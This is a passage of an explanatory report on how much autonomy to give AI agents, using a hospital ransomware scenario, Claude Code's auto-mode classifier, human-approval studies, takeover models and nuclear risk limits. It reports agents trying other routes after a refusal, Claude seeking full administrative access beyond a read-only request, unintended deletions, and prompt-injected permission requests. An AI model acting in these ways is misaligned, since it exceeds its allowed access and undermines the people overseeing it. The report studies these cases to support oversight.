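Someone who judges requests one at a time can miss their combined effect. If a ward has three medication terminals, disconnecting the first or second does little harm, but disconnecting the third as well leaves the nurses without prescriptions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

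### Moving an agent between levels

A permission table also needs rules for changing it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil, grades what an agent can do separately from what it may do. Capability runs from C1, a tool that returns results when called, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other protection. At A4 it pursues a goal without approval for each step. The agent's capability sets the highest permission that reviewers may consider, and within that limit they choose a level at which the risk is acceptable.

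ExxonMobil has deployed two systems one level below their ceilings. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4 but works at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data downstream. The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision but only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues say these deployments show that the framework is effective, but they don't compare them with the same systems at other levels or report how many accidents the lower levels prevented.

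The separation would save time in a crisis, because the hospital could raise or lower its agent's permissions without reassessing what the agent can do. This assumes that the earlier assessment still holds during an attack, which is doubtful if the testers only observed the agent under ordinary conditions.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, make an agent earn its permissions one skill at a time. The agent starts by observing, then drafts work that a person checks in full, then produces work that needs a person's approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It can't promote itself. After the first step, a person can authorise promotion only if people correct the agent's work less often than they did three review periods earlier and the correction rate is below a fixed limit. If the organisation has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the work must also pass.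 Demotion is automatic when corrections become too frequent or the work becomes too unfamiliar.

A falling correction rate may also mean that the reviewer is catching fewer errors. If 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, the correction rate is 9%. If the reviewer gets bored and catches only 30%, the rate drops to 3%, and the agent seems to make a third as many errors even though its error rate hasn't changed. To address this, Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors from time to time. A reviewer who finds only 30% of the planted errors probably catches a similar share of the real ones, so dividing 3% by 30% recovers the true error rate of 10%.

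The promotion rule has another flaw, which they don't discuss. It requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that has needed no corrections from the start can never qualify.

Their pilot study used an AI judge to score the quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the system had material on an expert's methods. The study didn't test promotion or demotion, so it provides no evidence about whether the rules promote the right agents.

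*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with no experiments, proposes matching an agent's permissions to its task. A trusted agent can have standing permission for reversible tasks where failure would do little harm. For high-stakes work, the agent gets access only for the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. The system withdraws access automatically if it detects suspicious behaviour or the agent's reputation suddenly drops. An agent that hands part of its task to another agent can pass on only the access needed for that part.

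Tomašev and colleagues name healthcare as a high-stakes field. If the hospital labeled all its machines high-stakes, every isolation would need approval and the ten-minute wait would return. Grading each machine separately avoids this, since many hospital computers only run spreadsheets and email.

A hospital can't collect several review periods of evidence in one night during the ransomware attack, so under Weber and Taneja's rule the agent would have to earn its promotion beforehand. Their automatic demotion could also remove the agent at the worst moment, because an attack looks unfamiliar. Similarly, under Shajari's design, a trading agent tested in calm markets loses authority when markets are in turmoil, because the evidence for trusting it no longer applies.

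Raising permissions in a crisis is hard to justify because people are under the most pressure to trust the agent when they have the least evidence that they should. Tests on staged attacks would provide some of the missing evidence.

### How people supervise agents in use

The best data on how people grant permissions come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

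Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's instructions), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stop checking every step and start watching for problems instead.

The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. Users interrupted most often (32%) to supply missing technical information or corrections, and another 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how often users stopped a dangerous action. The comparison may also mislead, because anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user and may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

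Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that last figure is right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would remove more than 99% of requests, but would still leave about 8,000 in a sample of this size. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, mostly without information about the wider systems in which the agents worked. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so a hospital can't assume that its share of irreversible actions is as low.

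People were also less involved in more complex work, playing some part in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, as it does for the hospital's approver.

### Manual approval compared with auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions. In this mode, a separate AI system, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions and allows them unless they look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

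According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were safe, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. People may think harder about a plan than about a single command, although they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

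An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the other figures can be calculated.

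| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, rather than six. A person clicking through requests is therefore a poor backup for a classifier.

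Anthropic was measuring its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a real database. The results also don't measure how often auto mode blocks safe commands. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, summarised by the website gu-log (2026), the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

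Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because another AI model judged the harm.

Outside organisations ran some of the tests. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. The miss rate across the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

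Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people caught so little, unless they review a few important changes more carefully than a long series of routine ones. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, except that sessions configured for HIPAA, the American law that protects medical records, still started with manual approval.

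The classifier's score doesn't apply to the hospital, because recognising a dangerous programming command is a different skill from recognising an infected machine. The finding about people is more likely to apply, because the hospital's approver also faces many similar requests in a row.

### The hospital's table

Nearly every machine in a hospital is in production by Podala Narasimha's definition, so the hospital has to divide that column further by how soon a patient would suffer if a machine stopped working. The table below shows the hospital's rules during the attack, which differ from its ordinary rules in only one cell.

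| Action | Test machines | Office machines | Clinical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read security logs and network traffic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: list machines to isolate | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Act: isolate a machine | Automatic | **Notify (normally approval)** | Approval |
| Destroy: wipe machines, delete backups or accounts | Approval | Approval | Denied |

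The three cells for observing are already at the highest level, so they can't be raised. The staff should check that the agent can see every part of the network before they rely on it to act, but it doesn't need access to patient records to find ransomware.

Proposing is also automatic on all three kinds of machine, and it becomes more useful during an attack. The agent can put the most urgent isolations at the top of the approver's list and show which ward uses each machine. The approver should sometimes check a machine lower on the list, in case the order is wrong.

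The agent can already isolate test machines without asking, so the staff can use these machines to check that isolation and reconnection both work before raising the permission anywhere else.

Isolating office machines is the permission to raise first. If the agent makes a mistake, someone loses a few hours of work, and a technician can reverse the isolation. Suppose 15 of the 20 machines infected each hour are in offices. The agent can then isolate those 15 immediately, which leaves five requests an hour for the person on duty. At ten minutes each, these take 50 minutes, so one person can just about keep up, although a request has to wait if two arrive together.

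The hospital should keep requiring approval for isolating clinical systems. If the approver falls behind, the next permission to raise would be for isolating clinical machines that have a working spare beside them, since a mistake there does less harm. Isolating the medication server or patient monitors should still require approval.

A short calculation shows why the two kinds of machine differ. Let q be the share of the agent's requests that are mistaken, c the share of those mistakes that the approver catches, w the harm of a wrong isolation and L the harm from delaying a correct one. Removing approval reduces harm when

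(1 − q)·L > c·q·w

The left side is the harm from delay that the hospital avoids, and the right side is the protection it gives up. If 5% of requests are mistaken and a delay causes half an hour of disruption on average, the left side is 0.475 hours. A wrong isolation in an office might cause one hour of disruption. If the approver catches half the mistakes, the right side is only 0.025 hours, so the hospital should raise the permission. If a wrong isolation of a clinical system does as much harm as 100 hours of disruption, the right side is 2.5 hours, so the hospital should keep requiring approval.

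With these numbers, approval for clinical systems is worth keeping as long as the approver is attentive enough to catch more than 9.5% of the mistakes. The testers in Anthropic's experiment fell below that level after 50 requests. At six approvals an hour, the hospital's approver would take more than eight hours to reach 50, but working through the night may reduce their attention as much sooner. The hospital should therefore bring in a fresh approver before it considers removing approval.

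No permissions for destructive actions should be raised. Nobody needs to wipe a test machine during an attack. Wiping an infected office laptop has no benefit, because isolation has already stopped the laptop from spreading the infection, and wiping it may destroy evidence of how the attacker got in. The agent should not be able to destroy anything on clinical systems, however severe the attack is. A technician can wipe a clinical machine if necessary.

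Some permissions need stricter limits than their names suggest. If nurses can't log in without the server that checks passwords, that server is a clinical system, even though it may be in an office. The whole hospital relies on backups, so the agent should never be able to delete them. It should not be able to create administrator accounts either, since staff might never find them all.

The one raised permission needs a limit on how much the agent can use it, as well as an end time. An attacker inside the network could trick the agent into shutting the offices down by making healthy machines look infected. The hospital might let the agent isolate up to 30 office machines an hour and have it stop sooner if new infections continue at the same rate.

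### Signs of a bad choice

It is a mistake to raise a permission just because people always approve it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software workers make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, and doesn't show that someone wants the agent to decide alone in future. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that three read permission requests carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. A hospital that plans to rely on its approval record should first check how long people spent on each request and whether they caught any mistakes planted as a test.

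Uninformative requests encourage the habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains. In the hospital, a request that gives only a machine's network address is also uninformative. The approver needs to know that the machine is the medication terminal on ward six and that someone is using it.

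A permission that covers a whole session is another warning sign, because the person who grants it has seen only the first request. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. Many had also written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which allows it to do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules. In the hospital, "isolate any machine tonight" would be such a rule, and it would cover the patient monitors.

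Refusals can fail too. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had turned down several requests, only to see the agent try another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If the approver refuses to let the hospital's agent disconnect a server, the agent might block all of the server's traffic instead, which would affect the ward in the same way. The rule should therefore forbid the effect, however the agent causes it, and the staff should treat repeated attempts to get around the rule as a reason to lower the agent's permissions.

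The agent's request for more permissions is a poor reason to grant them. Agents sometimes ask for more than a task needs even when nobody is attacking them. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control before auto mode stopped it. A March 2026 engineering post by Anthropic lists other actions that users hadn't intended, including deleting code branches and trying to alter a production database. During an attack, the intruder may also have planted the request through prompt injection. The hospital's agent can report that it is waiting for approvals and how many machines are infected, but a person should confirm those facts from another source before deciding whether to raise its permissions.

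## Deciding when people should take control back

During the attack, the hospital's agent can isolate office machines without approval. If it starts making mistakes, the staff must decide whether to require approval again, and later whether to let the agent act alone again. Switching after every mistake would waste the time that the higher permission saves. But mistakes can come in clusters, so more may follow a recent one.

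In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this decision with two ways of working. In one, an AI system acts alone with a minimal automatic safeguard. In the other, a person directs the work, still uses the AI's suggestions and chooses how much effort to spend checking them.

### How one mistake leads to others

An agent builds on its own earlier output, so one mistake can cause another. If the hospital's agent wrongly records a clean machine as infected, the agent may then suspect every machine that exchanged files with that one. Yan and colleagues call an incorrect claim of this kind a *state incident*. An *action incident* is an attempt to do something that the agent can't or mustn't do, such as isolating a machine that isn't on the network.

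They represent both with a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In simplified notation, the rate is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s, v)

Here λᵢ(t) is the current rate of incidents of type i, and μᵢ is the baseline rate without any earlier incidents. The sum covers every earlier incident, where s is the time it happened and j is its type. The function φᵢⱼ is how much that incident still adds to the rate when people check with effort v. Yan and colleagues assume that this amount fades with time and that checking reduces it.

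Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's agent has one type of incident and a baseline of 0.1 incidents an hour. Each incident adds 0.3 an hour, and this addition decays at a rate of 0.5 an hour, so it shrinks by about 39% every hour. Before it fades away, it produces 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, further incidents on average. Each of those leads to another 0.6, and so on, so the total from one first incident, including itself, is

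1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

If checking halves the added rate, the total falls to 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. If each incident added more than 0.5 an hour to the rate, it would cause more than one other incident on average, and the chain might never end.

Two incidents at once raise the rate to 0.7 an hour. The table shows how it falls if no more incidents follow.

| Hours since the two incidents | Rate if the agent works alone | Rate if checking halves the effect | Chance of no new incident so far, agent alone |
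|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 38% |
| 3.6 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 26% |

The rate takes about 3.6 hours without another incident to fall to 0.2, and an agent working alone has only about a one in four chance of going that long without one.

In this model, checking suppresses the effect of past mistakes only while people keep checking. If they take control for an hour, the middle columns show a rate of 0.28 during that hour, which jumps to 0.46 as soon as they stop checking. They should therefore decide when to hand control back based on the rate they expect without checking, rather than the lower rate they observe.

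### Evidence that mistakes cluster

Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict new ones, using two sets of records. The first came from programming agents working on five software projects. In one session, an agent tried to open a file in the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the correct one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing from a file that plainly contained it.

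The researchers used 163 of these sessions for fitting and tested the predictions on 78 held-out sessions, which contained 52 incidents. The Hawkes model predicted the timing of incidents better than a model that did not use history, by 10.0 nats (a unit of log-likelihood). This makes the observed timing about 21% more likely per incident, on average.

Only eight of the 78 sessions had more than one incident, so there is little evidence about what follows a mistake. In an earlier test on 26 sessions, the 95% interval for the gain included zero. The researchers had to judge from the records what counted as a mistake, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

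The second set contained 950 benchmark runs, in which 12 AI models worked through tasks with conflicting goals. An agent's tool call failed in 270 of 9,017 decisions, for example because the agent left out the command. Using history improved prediction here too, by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions.

Better prediction doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. Yan and colleagues note that a hard task can also produce a cluster of mistakes. If the agent keeps making mistakes on one ward because its machines run unusual software, staff who take over will face the same software, so taking control will help less than the formula implies. The paper does cite some experimental evidence of a causal effect. In one study, inserting errors into a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate, but not in the tested versions that reason before answering.

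### Results of switching in a simulation

Yan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a policy for switching control, which they tested only in a simulation. The score combines the quality of the work with penalties for operation, checking, handovers of control and unstable results. Its units have no practical meaning, but a score closer to zero is better.

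| Policy | Score when AI starts in control | Score when a person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |
| Learned switching, using the timing of incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Approximate best, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The learned policy did better than either permanent arrangement. But without information on how recent the incidents were, switching did worse than leaving a person in charge throughout, so a poor switching rule can be worse than never switching.

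This success is less impressive because the simulator uses the same Hawkes process that the policy was designed to track. The score also includes cost, and permanent human control was the most expensive of the three main policies, although it gave the best final quality and the steadiest results. An organisation that cares much more about safety than about staff time might reasonably choose it.

The policy was very sensitive to the fixed cost of human control. When runs started with AI in control, the policy gave people control 46% of the time. When that cost rose by a quarter, their share fell to 14%, and the average number of incidents per run rose from 5.4 to 6.2. An escalating crisis can have a similar effect by making skilled people scarce.

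### Whether people notice the mistakes

Yan and colleagues assume in their model that the supervisor sees each incident promptly. They acknowledge that delays would let incidents build up before anyone took over, and might make continuous supervision more valuable.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes had a defect that made them fail. People readily caught the defects that failed the checks but often missed the ones that passed, even when they felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, while others found evidence of a defect and misread it.

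If the hospital's agent wrongly isolates an office machine, the user will probably report it, but if it misses an infected one, people may not notice until the ransomware has spread further. A count of known mistakes will therefore make the agent look too cautious, even though the greater danger may be the infections it misses.

Watching more closely isn't a reliable solution. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 25.2% of software workers said their attention to their agents was limited or had declined. Bainbridge recommends automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the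 fault is beyond control.

Any rule that waits for a cluster of mistakes depends heavily on staff noticing them. If staff have an independent 50% chance of noticing each mistake, they will notice both mistakes in a pair only 25% of the time. A team that misses this many mistakes should consider taking control after a single known one.

### Whether people can still do the work

Yan and colleagues also treat the human controller as reliable, but Bainbridge gives reasons to doubt this. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may now be inexperienced. And operators usually take over because something is wrong, which is when they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

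*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. For half of the students, the automation only highlighted aircraft that might come too close, and for the other half it moved the aircraft apart itself. In both groups, the automation missed 6 of the 30 conflicts. The second group took 12.1 seconds longer than the first to resolve the missed conflicts, but resolved a similar share of them.

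Students did worse when they were busy or tired. For each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. The equivalent figure for fatigue was 1.40. These numbers may not apply to trained staff, and the experiment did not replicate several findings from the group's previous study. But the results suggest that approvers who have worked through the night are poor candidates to take over from an agent.

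The hospital made a similar change when it let the agent isolate office machines itself instead of only proposing isolations. Isolation became faster, but staff get less practice deciding which machines to isolate. Bainbridge suggests having operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, requires "unplug-the-agent" drills at its two highest levels of autonomy. Operators withdraw the agent and measure whether the staff on duty can take over in the time the work allows, which the agent's own performance figures don't measure.

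### Whether there is time to take over

The best measurements of how long people take to resume control come from cars that drive themselves until they need help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A system designed around the average will leave too little time for drivers who take far longer.

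These takeover times end when the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or brake, before the driver has fully dealt with the situation, so Liang and colleagues add a buffer. The studies that recommended a warning time implied a buffer of about 6 seconds, or two to three times the takeover time. However, drivers may treat an excessively long warning as a false alarm.

A hospital network takes much longer to understand than a road. Bainbridge notes that plant operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. If the hospital's staff need 15 minutes and the ratio from cars applies (which nobody has tested), they should have 45 to 60 minutes in total. Ransomware that reaches a new machine every three minutes would infect another 15 to 20 machines in that time.

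Stopping an agent and taking over its work are separate problems. Bainbridge argues that failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The switching policy can't provide that response because it sets the rate of switching, so a takeover happens after a random delay. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside their model.

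### A rule with two thresholds

In the full-information version of the model, a switch is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for handing over control. This creates a range in which whoever has control should keep it, much as a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 leaves it as it is in between. Without the penalty, people could take control whenever checking was worth the effort and return it as soon as it wasn't.

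In the hospital example, suppose each incident causes 20 hours of disruption, checking takes all of one person's time and halves the added rate, and each handover takes 1.5 hours of staff time. Checking then saves more time than it takes only while the agent's unchecked rate is above 0.2 incidents per hour, so that is the point at which to return control.

After a single incident, people would need to check for 2.2 hours before the rate fell to 0.2. They would prevent about 4 hours of disruption, for a net gain of 1.8 hours. This is less than the 3 hours that two handovers cost, so they should leave the agent alone. After two incidents at once, they would check for 3.6 hours and prevent 10 hours of disruption. The net gain of 6.4 hours easily covers the handovers. The point at which taking control becomes worthwhile is a rate of about 0.5 an hour, which the agent reaches if a second incident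 follows the first within about two hours. (The calculation ignores later knock-on incidents, which would strengthen the case for taking control.)

The staff can't calculate rates during an attack, but they can follow a rule based on these figures:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Any mistake that could seriously harm a patient, or a sign that an attacker controls the agent | Stops the agent automatically |
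| A second lesser mistake within two hours | Requires approval for isolations again |
| Less than four quiet hours since the last mistake, or its cause is unknown | Keeps requiring approval |
| Four quiet hours, and staff have found and corrected the cause | Considers letting the agent act alone again |

After two mistakes at once and then four hours without another, the expected rate is about 0.18. One new mistake would raise it to 0.48, just below the threshold for taking control, so the hospital would not have to take over again immediately. After a longer series of mistakes, the hospital would need to wait longer before handing control back.

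Hours without a mistake count only if the agent is still proposing isolations and people are checking them, since an idle agent makes no mistakes. Staff must also correct the cause of a mistake, because its effect may not fade by itself. If the agent's notes still list a clean machine as infected, that entry will be just as misleading after four hours.

It should take less evidence to remove control from an agent than to give it back, as in Weber and Taneja's scheme. In *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, promotion takes at least three to eight work cycles, but any team member can demote an agent at once. Demotion is also immediate if the team no longer has enough people to check the agent's work. In a crisis, this rule could return the work to a team that is already too small to do it.

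The two-threshold rule has drawbacks even when it works as intended. Even if mistakes were unrelated and came at the baseline rate, two would fall within two hours of each other about three times a week, and each time people would take over for at least four hours. The extra work may make staff reluctant to report mistakes. Taking control away from the agent can also cause harm directly.

The thresholds also depend on how many people are available. Restoring approval for every isolation would take four approvers instead of one. With the same invented figures, checking is then worthwhile only above a rate of 0.5 an hour, and taking control only after about three mistakes in quick succession. The hospital would need fewer approvers if it restored approval only for the group of machines on which the agent made its mistakes.

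An attack may also make the agent less reliable in general. If it raises the baseline to 0.3 incidents an hour, the rate cannot fall to the threshold of 0.2 while the attack lasts. Staff would then have to keep control until the attack ends, or change the threshold while under pressure to restore the agent's autonomy.

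## Limiting and authorising the added risk

Operators of American nuclear power plants often have to repair safety equipment while a reactor is running, so they must decide how much extra risk to accept and for how long. They follow rules, written in advance, that cover these decisions and specify whose permission they need. A hospital that gives its AI agent more freedom during an attack can use much of the same procedure, but it can't be as confident in its risk estimates as nuclear engineers are in theirs.

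### The limit on a temporary rise

A nuclear reactor has spare safety equipment, such as several pumps that can each help cool the core. When one pump breaks, the plant can keep running while engineers fix it, but only for a set period called the *completion time*, typically 72 hours or 7 days. If the repair takes longer, the plant must normally shut down.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), also called Regulatory Guide 1.177, describes how an operator can justify a longer period to the NRC. The 2021 update revised the terminology and the guidance on layered safeguards. It was still the latest version in the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list last reviewed in February 2026.

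The central calculation is short:

added probability = (core-damage frequency with the equipment out − ordinary core-damage frequency) × duration

This is the left side of the break-even test, applied to damage to the reactor core. The operator does the same calculation for a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. For a single outage, the NRC considers an added probability small if it is below 1 in a million for core damage and 1 in 10 million for a large early release. A one-time exception can allow up to ten times these probabilities if the operator takes effective compensatory measures.

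Suppose a broken pump raises the core-damage frequency from 2 to 10 in 100,000 a year. The increase is 8 in 100,000 a year, and a week is 7/365 of a year.

| Time with the pump out | Added chance of core damage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.7 in a million | Below the ordinary limit |
| 4.6 days | 1 in a million | At the ordinary limit |
| 7 days | 1.5 in a million | Possible only as a one-time exception with compensatory measures |

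A limit on single outages doesn't prevent an operator from having many of them, so the NRC also looks at the average increase in risk over a year, which depends on how often the equipment is out. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC, 2018), also called Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets the limits. An increase of less than 1 in a million a year is considered very small. An increase of up to 10 in a million is acceptable only if the plant's total core-damage frequency stays below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the NRC would not normally consider anything larger. Four of the three-day outages would add 2.6 in a million a year, which would be acceptable at this plant. Sixteen would exceed the upper limit, even though each is within the limit for a single outage.

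Multiplying by duration also hides short periods of very high risk. A one-hour outage could raise the core-damage frequency to more than 400 times its ordinary level and still add less than 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. The American industry's maintenance guideline, NUMARC 93-01, therefore tells operators to think carefully before voluntarily entering any condition with a core-damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 a year, however briefly. A hospital would need a similar ceiling on the hazard rate itself.

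The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases in risk while still protecting the public adequately. It chose to allow only small ones because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry. The operator has to show that its methods and data are good enough for the decision, and must always support its calculations with a sound engineering case.

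### Combinations of weakened safeguards

The NRC divides the assessment into three tiers. In Tier 1, the operator calculates the added risk, as above. In Tier 2, the operator identifies other equipment whose loss during the repair would be especially dangerous, and restricts work on it until the repair is finished. In Tier 3, the operator keeps checking the plant's condition, because nobody can list every dangerous combination beforehand. If something else breaks during the repair, the operator has to assess the risk again.

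Tier 2 matters because safeguards often multiply one another's effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital's agent has a 0.1% chance each month of making a serious error, meaning one that badly harms a patient or does permanent damage. Giving the agent more freedom makes such an error ten times as likely, and so does switching off the monitor that catches its errors. Over 48 hours, either change alone adds about 0.06 percentage points to the risk. Together they make a serious error a hundred times as likely and add about 0.66 percentage points, more than five times the sum of the separate increases.

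Plant operators should also avoid taking equipment out of service when bad weather is expected, and should check whether the work will bring in unfamiliar staff or create new ways to make mistakes. Longer repair periods make overlapping outages more likely. The effect on a plant's average risk is small, but the risk during an overlap can be large.

The reason for an outage also matters. If a pump fails, an identical pump may have the same defect, but the second pump is probably fine if engineers removed the first for routine maintenance while it was still healthy. A hospital should make the same distinction when it loses a safeguard. Taking a monitor offline for a planned upgrade gives the hospital little information about its other safeguards, but if a monitor missed an attack, the agent may miss it too, particularly if both run on the same AI model.

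Compensatory measures can offset some of the added risk. At a reactor, these include testing the spare pump before taking the main one out of service, and improving staff training. The operator must calculate the risk with and without each measure, and can't count one that it was already relying on. The NRC also warns against relying too heavily on procedures and training, because people tend to be optimistic about how well these will work.

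### The risk of stopping

Shutting down a reactor also carries risk. The plant goes through unusual states, and the fuel keeps producing heat afterwards that the cooling equipment must remove. If the broken equipment is part of that cooling system, it may be safer to repair it while the reactor is running.

The standard calculation leaves out the risk of shutting down, because it compares the plant with and without the equipment only while running. The NRC suggests comparing directly with shutting down when the result is near or slightly above the limit, and calls for some assessment of shutdown risk when the equipment removes heat after a shutdown. Suppose that a 7-day pump repair with the plant running adds 1.5 in a million to the chance of core damage, while shutting down, repairing the pump and restarting would add 1.8 in a million. Shutting down because the repair exceeds the limit would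 then increase the risk.

For the hospital, the equivalent of a shutdown is withdrawing the agent and isolating machines by hand. An assessment that counts only the agent's errors will make withdrawal look safe, even if the ransomware would reach a clinical system in the meantime. But people who want to keep a system running have an incentive to exaggerate the danger of stopping it, so they should have to estimate that danger as carefully as the danger of continuing.

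### The calculation for an AI agent

Take the hospital agent's serious-error rate of 0.1% a month, which rises to 1% while it can isolate office machines without approval. If the hospital allows this for 48 hours, the added probability is

(1% − 0.1%) × 2/30 = 0.06%

or about 1 in 1,700. The hospital would have accumulated the same risk in about 18 days under the ordinary rules.

Suppose the hospital had decided beforehand to accept an added risk of at most 0.1% from a single rise and 0.3% from all rises in a year. This rise adds 0.06%, which is within the first limit, and the hospital could repeat it four times without exceeding the second. If staff raised the permission for 48 hours every week, they would add about 3.1% a year, compared with an ordinary annual risk of 1.2%. Someone who approved each request separately would still see only 0.06% each time, which is within the limit for a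 single rise.

During those 48 hours, Tier 2 would bar the hospital from updating the agent's software, turning off its logs or giving the technician who reconnects machines another job. Under Tier 3, staff would reassess the permission if any of these safeguards failed. The technician counts as a compensatory measure only if the post is new. If the technician halves the raised rate to 0.5% a month, the added risk falls to just under 0.03%, but the hospital should record the figures with and without this reduction in case the technician is less effective than expected.

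### What doesn't carry over from reactors

The arithmetic is the same for an AI agent, but the hospital has no reliable way to get the 1%. A reactor's figure comes from a model, based on long operating experience, of how its parts fail and how those failures combine. Nobody has a validated model like this for AI agents.

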